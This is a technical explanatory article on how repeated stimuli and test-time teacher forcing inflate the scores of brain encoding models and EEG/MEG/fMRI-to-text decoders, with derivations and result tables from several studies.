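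4. The prediction for the test listener is b̂u. Its agreement with the recording depends on the sum of their products, (uᵀy₁)(uᵀy₃) ÷ (uᵀu + λ).
5. Averaging over the noise removes every term that contains e₁ or e₃. What remains is (uᵀs)² ÷ (uᵀu + λ).

A square can't be negative. If u happens to rise and fall with s, the model gives it a positive weight, and if u moves opposite to s, it gets a negative one. Either way, the same chance relationship recurs in the test data because s is the same. With a different piece in the test set, step 5 would instead give (u₁ᵀs₁)(u₃ᵀs₃) ÷ (u₁ᵀu₁ + λ). The two chance relationships in this product are unrelated, so it is negative as often as positive and averages zero.

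The validation set can't reveal the problem. Replacing y₃ with y₂ in the formula gives the agreement on the validation data, which is largest when λ is smallest, so the search for the best λ favors values near zero.

For several features and delays, the Red Team's random columns form a matrix U, and the expected agreement becomes

sᵀU(UᵀU + λI)⁻¹Uᵀs = Σⱼ [δⱼ² ÷ (δⱼ² + λ)] (vⱼᵀs)².

The right-hand side breaks U down into perpendicular patterns v₁, v₂ and so on, where δⱼ is the strength of pattern j. Each term is again a square, multiplied by a fraction that approaches 1 as λ approaches zero. Without a penalty, the expression is

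sᵀU(UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀs > 0.

The matrix U(UᵀU)⁻¹Uᵀ projects s onto the columns of U, giving the weighted sum of those columns that is closest to s. The model therefore reproduces the part of the shared response that the random curves can approximate, and that part also fits the next listener's response.

Kim's argument about the penalty is less rigorous than the rest. Kim treats the correlation as proportional to this expression, but computing a correlation also involves dividing by the size of the prediction, which depends on λ and on the noise the model fitted during training. With noisy training data, the best penalty can stay well above zero. The conclusion still holds because the expression is positive for every finite λ.

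### What makes the leak larger

In Kim's smallest simulation, each recording had 100 moments and the Red Team used two random features at three delays, so U had six columns. Over 200 runs, the random features gave a correlation of about zero when the test stimulus was new and about 0.5 when it was the same as in training.

The number of feature columns partly explains the size of the effect. On average, six columns of white noise capture 6/100 of the squared length of a curve with 100 time points, which corresponds to a correlation of about √0.06 = 0.24 with the noise-free response. The simulated correlation was higher because both the response and the random features drifted slowly. Slow curves have fewer independent ups and downs, so they are more likely to match by chance. The simulated responses also had very little noise. Two responses to the same stimulus correlated at about 0.8, far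 more than the EEG of two listeners would.

Kim then ran 2,916 combinations of settings with one feature, a thousand times each. The random feature's correlation stayed at zero without repetition. When stimuli were repeated, it increased with signal strength and the number of delays, and was highest when both the true and the random feature changed slowly.

A larger set of simulations used 5 to 20 features. With a strong signal, nine delays and at least 15 features, the random features under the leaky split predicted better than the true features did on new stimuli. Fifteen features at nine delays make 135 columns for only 100 moments, so the model can reproduce any response in its training data. The true features also predicted less accurately, because 100 moments are too few to estimate 135 weights properly. The number of recording channels made no difference, since the model fits each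 channel separately.

In the music data below, random features with more autocorrelation (the resemblance between a curve and its own recent past) make the leak worse, but according to the 2026 paper's summary, features with less autocorrelation do. The 2025 tables suggest an explanation, since the strong effect there concerned the correlation between different features, and features that resemble each other add little flexibility. A feature that changes as slowly as the brain response does is a bigger risk than white noise.

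### Two music experiments, analyzed wrongly on purpose

Kim tested the theory on real brain recordings from two 2020 experiments in which everybody heard the same music. Both studies measured how similarly different listeners respond, which requires repeating the music across listeners, and neither made the error. Kim ran the flawed analyses only as a demonstration.

Kaneshiro, who also led the Stanford picture study, and others had collected the EEG data from 48 people listening to Bollywood songs of about four and a half minutes each. Sachs and others had recorded fMRI from 39 people listening to two sad pieces and a happy one, each between three and nine minutes long. After the scan, they heard the pieces again and moved a slider to show how happy or sad they felt and how much they enjoyed the music. Kim treated these ratings as a third kind of response to predict.

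The true feature was the envelope of the music. For the meaningless features, Kim broke the envelope down into waves of different frequencies, shifted each wave by a random amount and added them up again. The result, a phase-randomized envelope, changes as smoothly as the real one, but its loud and quiet passages come at the wrong times. Kim made 100 of them for each analysis.

Each model used a third of its data for training, a third for validation and a third for testing. For the item-disjoint split, Kim fitted a separate model for each listener, training it on one piece and testing it on another. For the leaky split, Kim fitted a separate model for each piece, training it on some listeners and testing it on others, so the participants differed between training and test data but the music was the same.

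| Highest correlation | EEG | fMRI | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **New music in the test set** | | | |
| Real envelope | 0.047 | 0.118 | 0.161 |
| One random envelope | 0.006 | 0.052 | 0.061 |
| Average of 100 random envelopes | 0.001 | 0.008 | −0.004 |
| **Same music in the test set** | | | |
| Real envelope | 0.085 | 0.159 | 0.237 |
| One random envelope | 0.052 | 0.083 | 0.102 |
| Average of 100 random envelopes | 0.056 | 0.069 | 0.127 |

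Each figure is the highest value across electrodes, rating scales or voxels, the small cubes into which fMRI divides the brain. In the EEG data, a random envelope reached 0.052 under the leaky split, higher than the real envelope's 0.047 on new music. This did not happen in the fMRI or rating data, but in both, the leaky split raised the random envelopes' scores from about zero to more than half the real envelope's score on new music. For fMRI, the average of 100 random envelopes is a better guide than the single one, which reaches 0.052 even without a leak because the table reports the best of about 62,000 voxels.

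The real envelope also scored higher under the leaky split, by between 0.038 and 0.076. Kim attributes this to the brain's responses to timbre, rhythm and pitch, which the envelope doesn't describe but the model can partly learn when the music repeats. Some of the gain could also come from having more training data. In the fMRI analysis, the model for a piece trains on 13 listeners, while the model for a listener trains on one recording of one piece. This doesn't affect the evidence from the random envelopes, since more training data can't make a meaningless feature predict new music.

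The leak was weaker but still present with white noise, which had an average correlation of about 0.04 in fMRI, compared with 0.069 for the random envelopes. The leak also grew with the number of delays. The random envelopes averaged 0.053 with three delays, 0.069 with seven and 0.085 with 13, while the real envelope scored 0.117, 0.118 and 0.105 on new music at the same settings. A researcher who compared these settings under the leaky split would conclude that more delays make a better model.

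The penalties fell as the theory predicts, although not always to zero. In fMRI, the smallest penalty in any voxel was 10⁻²⁰ under the leaky split, compared with more than 10⁷ for a random envelope on new music. For the ratings, the smallest average penalty for random envelopes fell from about 10¹² to about 10⁶·⁵, which is still heavy. The random envelopes nevertheless predicted the ratings, because correlation doesn't depend on the size of a prediction, only on its shape.

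### A false map in the right place

In the EEG data, the random envelopes scored highest at electrodes over the front and center of the scalp, where responses to sound normally appear. In the fMRI data, they scored highest in the auditory cortex on both sides of the brain. The maps of these scores looked almost the same as the maps for the real envelope on new music.

In the formula, the random features' score depends on s, so it is high wherever the music evokes a strong response that all listeners share. The map correctly shows where brain activity tracks the music, but nearly any feature would produce it. Intersubject correlation, which Nastase and colleagues describe, would give a similar map without any features.

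Neuroscientists often treat a plausible location as support for a result. If a feature predicts activity in the auditory cortex, they infer that this region processes the feature. Kim notes that the same reasoning would imply that the auditory cortex encodes random noise that the participants never heard. In fMRI, the leak also produced significant results in visual areas at the back of the brain and in the inferior frontal cortex, where researchers don't expect loudness to be encoded. A careful researcher might find that suspicious, but someone testing a new, more abstract feature could just as easily present it as a discovery.

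The model's weights can help reveal a spurious feature. Across 100 random envelopes, the fMRI weights showed no consistent pattern and averaged nearly zero. But a real study usually tests one hypothesized feature, so it has only one set of weights to inspect. Even for white noise, the weights' spatial pattern across the brain resembled an auditory response, and only their pattern over the delays differed from that of the real feature.

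### Testing against random features

Many researchers compare their feature's correlation with a null distribution rather than with zero. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026) defines this distribution as the spread of correlations to expect when the two signals are unrelated. Researchers can build one by running the same analysis on many phase-randomized copies of the feature. This is a good method because smooth signals often correlate by chance, and the copies are as smooth as the feature.

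If the split is leaky, however, the copies also score too high. This shifts the null distribution up, so a feature that the brain does encode has to beat higher scores. In the EEG data, the real envelope's lead over the average random envelope was 0.046 on new music and 0.029 under the leaky split. The lead fell from 0.110 to 0.090 in fMRI and from 0.165 to 0.110 for the ratings. A leak that produces false discoveries in a test against zero can therefore hide real effects in a test against random features.

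Even this test can produce false discoveries if the random features are a poor match for the feature being tested. In fMRI, phase-randomized envelopes scored about 0.03 higher than white noise under the leaky split, although both are meaningless. A smooth but irrelevant feature would therefore tend to beat a null distribution built from white noise.

Comparing two models doesn't solve the problem either. For example, to test whether the brain follows the beat, researchers fit one model with the envelope and another with the envelope and the beats, then subtract the scores. Kim and others used this method in a 2021 study. When the test stimuli are new, the penalty suppresses beats that don't help. When they are repeated from training, the extra columns let the larger model reproduce the shared response more closely, so its score goes up whether or not the brain follows the beat.

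### Why the flawed split looks legitimate

A machine-learning researcher would probably spot the repeated music at once, but neuroscientists have learned to look for double-dipping instead. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of a group of neurons whose average activity does not change after some manipulation. The researchers then sort the neurons by their activity before the manipulation and find that the quiet ones became more active. But some of those neurons were quiet only by chance and would have become more active without it.

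Leaving out a listener prevents that error, but the same music still appears in both the training and test data. In 2025, Kim compared item leakage to putting one twin in the training set and the other in the test set. The twins are different people with separate measurements, but what they share can make a prediction look successful.

Researchers also know leave-one-participant-out cross-validation as a respectable method from studies that classify patterns of brain activity. *Linear Modeling of Neurophysiological Responses to Speech and Other Continuous Stimuli* (Crosse, Zuk and colleagues, 2021), a methods guide, recommends building a "subject-independent model". According to Kim, newcomers can misread this sound advice, split the data by participant, and end up with a model specific to one piece of music.

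Researchers also have practical reasons to pool listeners. A single person's recording is noisy, and patients, young children and elderly people can't spend many hours in a laboratory. An analysis can pool listeners without the leak by averaging all listeners' responses to each piece and then splitting the data by piece.

### How far the problem extends

The same leak can occur when researchers reduce the response to each picture or short sound to a single number per voxel. They usually present the items in a different order in each scanner run, but this doesn't prevent the leak, because the analysis then sorts the responses by item and restores the repeated pattern. If they train on the even runs and test on the odd runs, random features can again predict the responses.

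The Stanford case contradicts Kim's reason for exempting classification, which is that repetition is unavoidable because a classifier needs training examples of every class. Only the classes have to repeat, so the test set can use new pictures. Kim also observes that a classifier can handle an unseen instance of a known class, which is what an item-disjoint split tests.

Nobody knows how many published encoding studies have this flaw. Kim writes that a preliminary look suggests it is not uncommon in research with natural stimuli, but gives no count. Many leading groups avoid the problem by recording responses to a separate test stimulus. A reviewer's spot-check in *Open reviews* (2025) suggests that most studies comparing language models with the brain avoid shuffled splits, a related error. The risk is greatest when someone fits an encoding model to data that others collected to measure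 synchrony between listeners.

Kim tested only ridge regression with a single penalty, and only on EEG, fMRI and ratings. Other methods are also tuned on validation data, so repeated stimuli should cause much the same problem, but the size of the effect could be quite different. Recordings from electrodes inside the brain would be an important test, because they usually have a much clearer signal, and a clearer signal made the leak larger in the simulations.

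## Text from reading and listening: two corpora, six ways of splitting

Brain-to-text decoders write out the sentence a person was reading or the story a person was hearing. Repeated items can inflate their scores far more than those of the models in the last two cases, because a language model trained on a sentence can reproduce all of it. Yin, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Rethinking Cross-Subject Data Splitting for Brain-to-Text Decoding* and concluded that every existing way of splitting such data across participants lets test data into training. One published model scored three times as high under a participant-disjoint split as it did on new text.

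Some papers leak test sentences into training, but most of the papers below that use the main reading corpus do not. Many of the scores in this field are too high for a different reason.

### The two corpora

ZuCo, the Zurich Cognitive Language Processing Corpus, combines EEG with eye tracking. *ZuCo, a simultaneous EEG and eye-tracking resource for natural sentence reading* (Hollenstein, Rotsztejn and colleagues, 2018) describes recordings from 12 native English speakers, who each read for four to six hours. They read 400 sentences from film reviews and 300 from Wikipedia normally, and searched another 407 Wikipedia sentences for a particular kind of fact, such as a person's employer. Everyone read the sentences in the same order but at their own speed. Because the eye tracker shows which word a reader is looking at, researchers can extract the EEG for each word. *ZuCo 2.0* (Hollenstein,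 Troendle and colleagues, 2019) added 18 readers and 739 sentences, 349 for normal reading and 390 for the search task.

Narratives is a collection of fMRI recordings of people listening to spoken stories, which Nastase, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe in *The “Narratives” fMRI dataset for evaluating models of naturalistic language comprehension*. It covers 345 listeners and 27 stories. In data that *Shared functional specialization in transformer-based language models and the human brain* takes from the collection, 45 people heard one 13-minute story of about 1,500 words. The scanner recorded an image of the brain every 1.5 seconds, 534 in all, so each image covers nearly three words. A decoder receives a run of images and must output the words the person heard in that time.

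Both corpora contain many recordings of each text, each from a different person. ZuCo has 12 or 18 recordings of nearly every sentence, and the 13-minute story has 45.

### How a decoder learns to do without the brain signal

Wang and Ji (2021), in *Open Vocabulary Electroencephalography-To-Text Decoding and Zero-shot Sentiment Classification*, started the line of work on ZuCo that most later decoders follow. Earlier systems chose among a few hundred words. Wang and Ji attached an EEG encoder to BART, a language model that had already trained on a large amount of text, and let it write with BART's full vocabulary of 50,265 words and word pieces. The model assigns a sentence S, given the EEG recording E, the probability

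p(S | E) = p(s₁ | E) × p(s₂ | E, s₁) × p(s₃ | E, s₁, s₂) × …

where s₁, s₂ and so on are the successive words. Every factor after the first has two sources of information, the EEG and the words so far. During training, researchers give the decoder the true previous words, whatever the decoder itself would have written. This technique, called *teacher forcing*, makes training faster and more stable, and there is nothing wrong with it at that stage.

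However, it lets the decoder predict words without relying on the EEG. The EEG of one word is faint and noisy, while the previous words often narrow the next one down to a few candidates, and BART is already good at predicting from that context. Training rewards correct predictions whether they come from the EEG or the text, so the decoder can improve by getting better at text alone.

Repeated sentences make this much worse. Wang and Ji's best model trained on 10,710 recordings of only about 840 different sentences, or roughly 13 recordings of each. With 30 passes through the data, as in a later replication, the decoder is trained on each sentence almost 400 times. The EEG differs between readers but the words are the same, so the simplest thing to learn is the sentence. After that, the decoder needs only a few correct words to produce the rest.

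A decoder that has memorised its training sentences will do extremely well if the test sentences are among them, but the memorisation won't help it with new sentences.

### Six splits

Yin and colleagues distinguish two kinds of leakage and give a separate rate for each. Brain-signal leakage occurs when recordings from the test participants also appear in training. Text leakage occurs when words that the decoder has to produce in the test also appear in training. A corpus in which many people share the same texts can be split in five simple ways, and the sixth row of the table shows the split that Yin and colleagues propose.

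| Split | Are test participants in training? | Is test text in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Random short pieces of all recordings | yes | yes |
| Random whole recordings | yes | yes |
| Start of every recording for training, end for testing | yes | no, but the start of the same story is |
| By participant | no | yes |
| By text | yes | no |
| By participant and by text | no | no |

Assigning pieces to training and test at random is the worst of these splits. If 80 percent of the pieces go into training, a test passage from the story with 45 listeners also appears there in the recordings of about 35 other people. Neighbouring pieces from the test listener are in training too, and because blood oxygen changes slowly, the brain images at the edges of a piece partly reflect the words next to it. Assigning whole recordings at random removes the problem of neighbouring pieces, but the same text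 still appears in both training and test. At the same 80 percent, a ZuCo sentence with 12 readers has about nine other recordings in training.

Splitting by time is harder to judge. In ZuCo 1.0 all participants read the sentences in the same order, so the first 80 percent are the same for everyone, and splitting by time amounts to splitting by text. If each reader had a different random order, the same split would put nearly every test sentence into the training set. In a story, the last few minutes are new text, but the characters, names and speaker's voice are familiar.

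The split by participant leaks the text completely, just as it leaked the film clips in the EEG emotion datasets.

### A leak worth 40 points

Yin and colleagues showed the damage with UniCoRN, a 2023 model that can decode either fMRI or EEG. They trained it on ZuCo under the participant split and under their own clean split, then scored each version on its own split's test set and on text that was in neither training set. In a further test they shuffled the brain signals. The scores are BLEU-1.

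| | Participant split | Clean split |
|---|---|---|
| Own test set | 58.09 | 23.32 |
| Unseen text | 18.54 | 22.89 |
| Own test set, shuffled signals | 59.23 | 19.38 |

The participant split inflated the score by 39.6 points. The score was 23.32 on a clean test set, close to the 22.89 on unseen text, as it should be.

The test with shuffled signals is more informative. Under the participant split, UniCoRN scored about one point higher with shuffled EEG than with real EEG, so its 58 points did not come from brain activity. A decoder that generated text freely from a meaningless signal could recite a memorised sentence, but it could not select the right one. To reach 59 it needed some other clue, most likely the true previous words during testing as well as training.

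Shuffling the signals lowered the clean model's score by only 3.9 points. That is the whole measurable benefit of having the right person's EEG for the right sentence, on a scale where common words alone account for about 19 points. The drop may not reflect the meaning of what people read. A decoder that receives one set of numbers per word also receives the sentence's length, and an output of the right length scores better. If the shuffling also mixed up the lengths, part of the drop comes from losing that information.

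The model from the participant split was also 4.4 points worse than the clean one on unseen text, even though the clean split, which keeps both participants and texts apart, leaves less data to train on. A leaky validation set probably explains this. Researchers usually stop training when the validation score stops improving. If the validation sentences are also in the training set, the score keeps rising as the model memorises them, and researchers keep a badly overfitted version. The ridge penalty failed to constrain Kim's random music features in much the same way.

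### Splitting a graph

To keep any participant or text from appearing in more than one group, Yin and colleagues represent the corpus as a graph. Each participant and each text is a point, and each recording is a line joining a participant to the text they read or heard. The researcher assigns every point to training, validation or test and keeps only the recordings whose participant and text are in the same group.

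The researcher must discard the other recordings. For example, when a training participant reads a test sentence, putting that recording in the training set leaks the sentence, and putting it in the test set means testing on a participant the model has already seen.

The amount of data lost depends on how the graph is connected. In ZuCo 1.0 every reader is joined to nearly every sentence, so any division cuts many lines. Narratives is less densely connected because the listeners heard different stories. If the 45 people who heard one story had heard nothing else, they and their story could move into the test set without cutting any lines. The aim is to find a division that cuts as few lines as possible while leaving enough data in each group.

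The two ZuCo releases, one with 12 readers and one with 18, are nearly separate datasets. A researcher could train on one and test on the other after removing only the sentences that occur in both. But the test set would then differ from the training set in its recording campaign as well as its readers and texts, so a poor score would be hard to interpret.

### Do all current splits leak?

Yin and colleagues write that all current splitting methods suffer from leakage. For the text in ZuCo, the papers' descriptions of their splits contradict this. Wang and Ji divided the data of each reading task 80/10/10 by unique sentence, and state that the test sentences are totally unseen. *ETS* (2025), a later decoder, also defines its task with entirely unseen test sentences. Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, rebuilt Wang and Ji's model and also divided the data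 by unique sentence. The published BLEU-1 of 40.1 for Wang and Ji's best model is therefore not a result of the leak that gave UniCoRN its 58.

Splitting each task separately, however, can still put the same sentence in both training and test data, because some sentences belong to more than one task. In ZuCo 1.0, 48 Wikipedia sentences occur in both the normal reading and the search task. Wang and Ji trained one model on data that included both tasks. If each task were split at random, about eight of the 48 sentences would have one copy in training and the other in the test set. There is little sign that this affected the scores, since adding the search task raised BLEU-1 only from 37.1 to 37.4.

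Zhou and Liu (2026), in *EEGHyena2*, counted the overlap in the combination that most recent work uses, which leaves out the search tasks and adds the normal reading from ZuCo 2.0. After they removed faulty recordings, 984 different sentences remained, and again 48 occurred in more than one task. This must be a different overlap, between the Wikipedia texts of the two releases, because film reviews and Wikipedia don't share sentences. Five of the 48 were in more than one part of the split.

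The five sentences are a small leak. The test set holds roughly 105 sentences, so they would make up less than 5 percent of it even if all five appeared in both training and test. Matching sentences by their text before splitting, and assigning each one once for the whole corpus, would be a simple fix. The leak matters mainly as an example of how small errors persist when a benchmark's split is reused. Zhou and Liu kept the split of an earlier decoder to make the scores comparable, so the five sentences were in that decoder's data as well.

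Yin and colleagues' claim holds up better for participants. Wang and Ji trained their best model on 30 readers and scored it on other sentences read by the same 30. Under Kapoor and Narayanan's rule, whether this counts as leakage depends on the scientific claim. The training and test sets can share readers if everyone who uses the decoder will supply training data, but not if the decoder should work for new people. The title of Yin and colleagues' paper is about decoding across participants.

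In ZuCo, a model can also benefit from having seen the same readers in training. Zhou and Liu trained a simple linear classifier to identify the reader from the EEG of one word, and it was right about 90 percent of the time with 30 readers. The 18 readers of ZuCo 2.0 read no film reviews, so a model that recognises one of them can rule out film reviews and predict a sentence from Wikipedia, where an opening such as "He was" is likely.

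### True words at test time

The high scores on new sentences come mostly from teacher forcing during the test. Jo and colleagues point out that the evaluation gave Wang and Ji's model the true previous word at every step, which they call implicit teacher forcing. The decoder only has to guess each next word from a correct beginning instead of writing a whole sentence, and its mistakes never carry over to later words. A person communicating through such a device can't supply the true words in advance.

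Some of Wang and Ji's own examples show the effect. They report that the model could decode names absent from the training data, such as "Puerto Rico" and "George W. Bush", but a language model that has just received "Puerto" can continue with "Rico" with almost no help from EEG. For a sentence about the German chemist Adolf Otto Reinhold Windaus, the output contained "Hitler". The more likely reason is that the decoder had been given the word "Adolf", though Wang and Ji took the output as a case in which the model got the type of name right.

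Jo and colleagues tested this by training Wang and Ji's design, with each of three pretrained language models (BART, Pegasus and T5), once on real EEG and once on random numbers. They then tested each version on both kinds of input, with and without the true previous words. The table shows BLEU-1 for the models trained and tested on the same kind of input.

| Language model | Data | EEG, true words given | Noise, true words given | EEG, own words | Noise, own words |
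|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | ZuCo 1.0 | 39.31 | 39.69 | 13.69 | 14.22 |
| Pegasus | ZuCo 1.0 | 38.18 | 39.17 | 8.47 | 9.06 |
| T5 | ZuCo 1.0 | 43.50 | 43.63 | 16.64 | 15.54 |
| BART | ZuCo 1.0 and 2.0 | 41.22 | 41.61 | 11.58 | 11.78 |
| Pegasus | ZuCo 1.0 and 2.0 | 41.18 | 41.73 | 10.57 | 9.08 |
| T5 | ZuCo 1.0 and 2.0 | 46.03 | 45.75 | 16.76 | 16.26 |

With the true words, the models that never received any EEG scored as well as the others, and slightly better in five of the six rows. When the models had to continue from their own words, the scores fell to between about a fifth and two fifths of what they had been. (Jo and colleagues describe the boost from teacher forcing as at least threefold. For the models that used EEG, their tables give 2.6 to 4.5 times.)

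One test sentence gave a lukewarm opinion of a film. When given the true words, the EEG model and the noise model produced the same string, a jumble with "good", "but" and "one" in the right places. Without them, the EEG model wrote "He was elected to the United States House of Representatives in 1946." The noise model's output also began with "He was", but went on to mention a degree from the University of Virginia.

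There is one faint hint of a signal in T5's results. When T5 generated its own words, it scored highest if it was both trained and tested on EEG, and replacing the test EEG with noise lowered its score by 1.2 points on one dataset and 1.1 on the other. BART shows no such pattern, and the tables give no margins of error, so a difference this small could easily be chance.

The expanded journal version, *Evaluating EEG-to-text models through noise-based performance analysis* (2025), again finds that many models do at least as well on noise as on EEG, and suggests that they memorise patterns instead of learning from the EEG. "Memorise" fits UniCoRN under the participant split better than it fits these models, because nearly all of the test sentences here are new. The decoder instead uses general knowledge of English and the typical phrasing of short biographies and film reviews.

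### Two errors with the same symptom

Item leakage and teacher forcing during the test need different repairs, although both produce a high score that survives when noise replaces the EEG. An item-disjoint split doesn't stop the decoder from receiving the true words during the test, as Jo and colleagues' results show. Making the decoder continue from its own words fixes that, but the decoder may still have seen the test sentences in training.

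The two errors also reinforce each other. A decoder given the true preceding words of a new sentence can only predict a plausible next word, but if the sentence was in its training set, it can use those words to identify the memorised text and continue it.

Noise-input controls are worth running, but they can't show that a split is free of leakage. A decoder that generates its own words could recognise a familiar sentence from a new reader's EEG, output that sentence and score well. It would pass the control, because recognition needs the signal and the score would collapse if noise replaced the EEG. Yet it would fail on any sentence outside its training set, and only a test on new items would reveal this. The EEG models in the Stanford picture case also used the brain signal, partly to recognise the picture.

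### What is left without the true words

Several groups have since tried testing without teacher forcing. *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) explains that others had kept it because, without the true words, the models produce nothing useful enough to assess. It cites DeWave, a well-known 2023 system whose developers state that they use teacher forcing to keep errors from accumulating, which turns decoding into a series of separate word classifications.

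Changing the score doesn't fix a test that gives the model the correct sentence. *Escaping the BLEU Trap* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the output of Wang and Ji's model was closer in meaning to the correct sentence than to 23 others. When the model was given the true words, its output was closest to the correct sentence 68.5 percent of the time, compared with 4.2 percent by chance. This doesn't show that the model can read, because its output follows the sentence it was given word by word. Jo and colleagues got the same BLEU scores from the same design with noise as input.

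Wang and colleagues also examined GLIM, a more recent decoder that generates its own words. Given pure noise, it still produced fluent sentences in its usual templates, often starting with "He was" or "The movie". Their own system, SemKey, first predicts the sentence's topic, sentiment, length and predictability from the EEG, and a language model then generates text to fit that description. Given noise, SemKey outputs disordered fragments, which shows that it depends on its input. This is an improvement, but the topic can only be biography or film review, and a good guess at topic and length already makes many common words match.

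In *Guiding LLMs to decode text via aligning semantics in EEG signals* (2026), a language model proposes about 300 words for each position and the EEG picks one. The published BLEU-1 is 21.3, compared with 14.6 when the word is picked at random, so the EEG appears to add almost seven points. Zhou and Liu, who built their own decoder for the same benchmark, used a stronger baseline. They gave the language model Llama-2 a target length and the same starting text as the decoders, which is the sentence up to its first fixated word, and let it write the rest without any EEG. Llama-2 scored 20.8, and their decoder scored 21.4 with EEG.

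Llama-2 on its own scored higher than Zhou and Liu's decoder on measures that reward longer matching phrases. The decoder scored higher on single-word matches, with an F1 score (an average of precision and recall) of 23.3 against 21.0, but the extra matches were mostly function words, such as "the" and "of", and the opening words it had been given. For words that carry meaning, the decoder scored 1.4 out of 100 after that opening, and Llama-2 scored 1.9.

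One likely reason is that the EEG from a single word carries little information about it. Zhou and Liu tested whether it shows if the word is a content word, like "comedy", or a function word. Their measure was the chance that the classifier ranks a random content word above a random function word, which is 50 percent for guessing. The classifier reached 53 percent with EEG. It reached 64 percent with eye movements, since readers look longer at content words and skip nearly half of the function words. Averaging the EEG of 64 words of the same class raised the score to about 80 percent, so the brain does respond differently to the two classes, but a decoder working from one reading of a sentence doesn't have 64 recordings of a word to average.

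Zhou and Liu also trained their decoder on ROAMM, a newer corpus in which 44 people read articles and the same pages recur. They assigned whole article pages to training, validation or test, so all readings of a page stayed in the same set. Their decoder reached a BLEU-1 of 19.9, close to its result on ZuCo and far below 58.

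## Sentences from story listening: new listeners, same stories

Unlike Zhou and Liu, researchers who decode text from people listening to stories have often split the data by trial or by listener, so the test sentences also appear in the training data. Much of this work uses two public corpora that contain very little text.

### How little text there is

The Gwilliams corpus, also known as MEG-MASC, contains MEG recordings of 27 people listening to four short stories read by synthetic voices. According to *Interpretable MEG Decoding of Perceived Speech* (2026), 22 of them came for two sessions and five for one, for a total of 49 recordings of about an hour each. Both sessions used the same stories, which together last 54 minutes and have about 11,000 words. Between passages, the experimenters played lists of random words from the preceding minutes.

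The Brennan corpus contains EEG from 49 people who heard the first chapter of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, which takes 12.4 minutes. *BrainECHO* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2024) used the 33 listeners who did well on a comprehension quiz and cut the chapter into 140 segments of at most 12 seconds.

| | Gwilliams | Brennan |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | MEG | EEG |
| Listeners | 27 | 33 |
| Distinct sentences or segments | 661 | 140 |
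| Trials | 29,174 | 4,620 |
| Trials per sentence | about 44 | 33 |

If a random 80 percent of the Gwilliams trials go into training, the training data contains about 35 recordings of each test sentence. If three Brennan listeners are held out for testing and three more for validation, the training data contains 27 recordings of every test segment.

### NeuSpeech on known and new sentences

Yang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *NeuSpeech*, fed MEG directly into Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. They replaced Whisper's first layer so that it would accept MEG channels, and trained only the encoder, the part that processes the input. They divided the Gwilliams trials 80/10/10 at random and reported a BLEU-1 of 60.30. (One table in the paper prints 57.68.)

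This score avoids the two weaknesses that undermined most of the ZuCo results. NeuSpeech generates text using its own previous words, without teacher forcing, and it scored zero when noise replaced the MEG. However, nearly every test sentence was also in the training set.

Yang and colleagues report three stricter tests in the supplement. BLEU-1 was 53.16 when they held out everyone's second session, 6.91 when they held out the shortest story, and 6.54 when they held out a random tenth of the sentences. The random split therefore inflated the score by about 54 points, more than the 40 points that Yin and colleagues measured for UniCoRN. The tests on new text used a slightly different method of choosing words, but this can hardly explain a gap of that size.

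Yang and colleagues note that 6.5 is well above the zero for noise, and conclude that the model generalizes to new sentences. But zero is too low a baseline, because any fluent English sentence shares some words with the right answer. Yang and colleagues trained Wang and Ji's decoder on the Gwilliams data, and without the true previous words it produced stock sentences for nearly everything, such as one beginning "He said he had no idea how long". It still scored 9.21. The test set was different, but this suggests that 6.5 is no better than irrelevant text would score. According to *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2025), NeuSpeech does not beat chance on BLEU.

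Yang and colleagues trained NeuSpeech on clips of varying length and tested it on single words, which it identified correctly 5.8 percent of the time. They compare this with a chance rate of 0.04 percent, or one in 2,251. That rate assumes all words are equally common, but "the" alone makes up about 5 percent of ordinary English text. If the test words were as unevenly distributed as in the stories, a model that always answered "the" would do nearly as well.

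### High scores for people the model has never met

Li and colleagues trained four decoders on the Brennan corpus, including their own model, BrainECHO, and MAD, a 2024 successor to NeuSpeech that also learns to match brain signals to the audio. They tested the decoders on three listeners who were not in the training data. The table includes BLEU-4, which also counts matching runs of two, three and four words.

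| Model | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Ji's decoder | 8.82 | 1.44 | 233.99 |
| MAD | 80.34 | 78.15 | 42.14 |
| NeuSpeech | 85.31 | 83.75 | 16.97 |
| BrainECHO | 89.78 | 88.55 | 11.72 |

The model only has to identify which of 140 known segments the person heard. If it picks the right one, it can write out the whole segment from memory with every word correct. These figures therefore don't show that EEG allows nearly perfect transcription of what a new listener is hearing.

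Suppose BrainECHO identifies the segment on a share p of the trials and otherwise writes an unrelated sentence. Its score on pure noise, 4.75, is a reasonable guess at what unrelated output earns. The expected BLEU-1 is then

100p + 4.75(1 − p),

which equals 89.78 when p is 0.89. Unrelated sentences almost never share four words in a row, so BLEU-4 should be about 100p, and 88.55 gives the same p. This explains why BLEU-4 is almost as high as BLEU-1. When Yang and colleagues gave unmodified Whisper the actual sound of the Gwilliams stories, BLEU-1 was 67.79 and BLEU-4 only 45.78, because a system that really transcribes makes scattered mistakes that break up the runs of words.

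On the Gwilliams data, BrainECHO scored a BLEU-1 of 73.35 from MEG, higher than Whisper's score from the audio. BrainECHO's training data included all of these stories, while Whisper's included none.

BrainECHO's mistakes also look like failed lookups. For "There were doors all around the hall", it wrote "not much larger than a rat hole", another phrase from the same chapter. From the Gwilliams data, it reproduced the random word list "holding fidgeting conveyed glanced after sure rotting believing suppose water malignant replied" without error. Knowledge of English would not help a decoder guess that list, and a decoder is very unlikely to be able to read each word separately from such noisy signals. The simplest explanation is that the list was in the training data.

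A leaky split makes high scores possible but doesn't guarantee them. Wang and Ji's decoder did not benefit from the leak on Brennan. MAD scored 80 on Brennan but only 3.93 when Li and colleagues trained it on a random split of Gwilliams. They suggest that MAD's method of matching brain signals to audio works poorly on long recordings.

### What tells the model which sentence it is

Two obvious clues could work for a new listener. One is the shared response c(t), which a passage evokes in everybody. The other is the length of the recording. Everyone heard the same audio, so a given sentence lasts the same time for every listener, and its duration alone may be nearly enough to identify it among 140.

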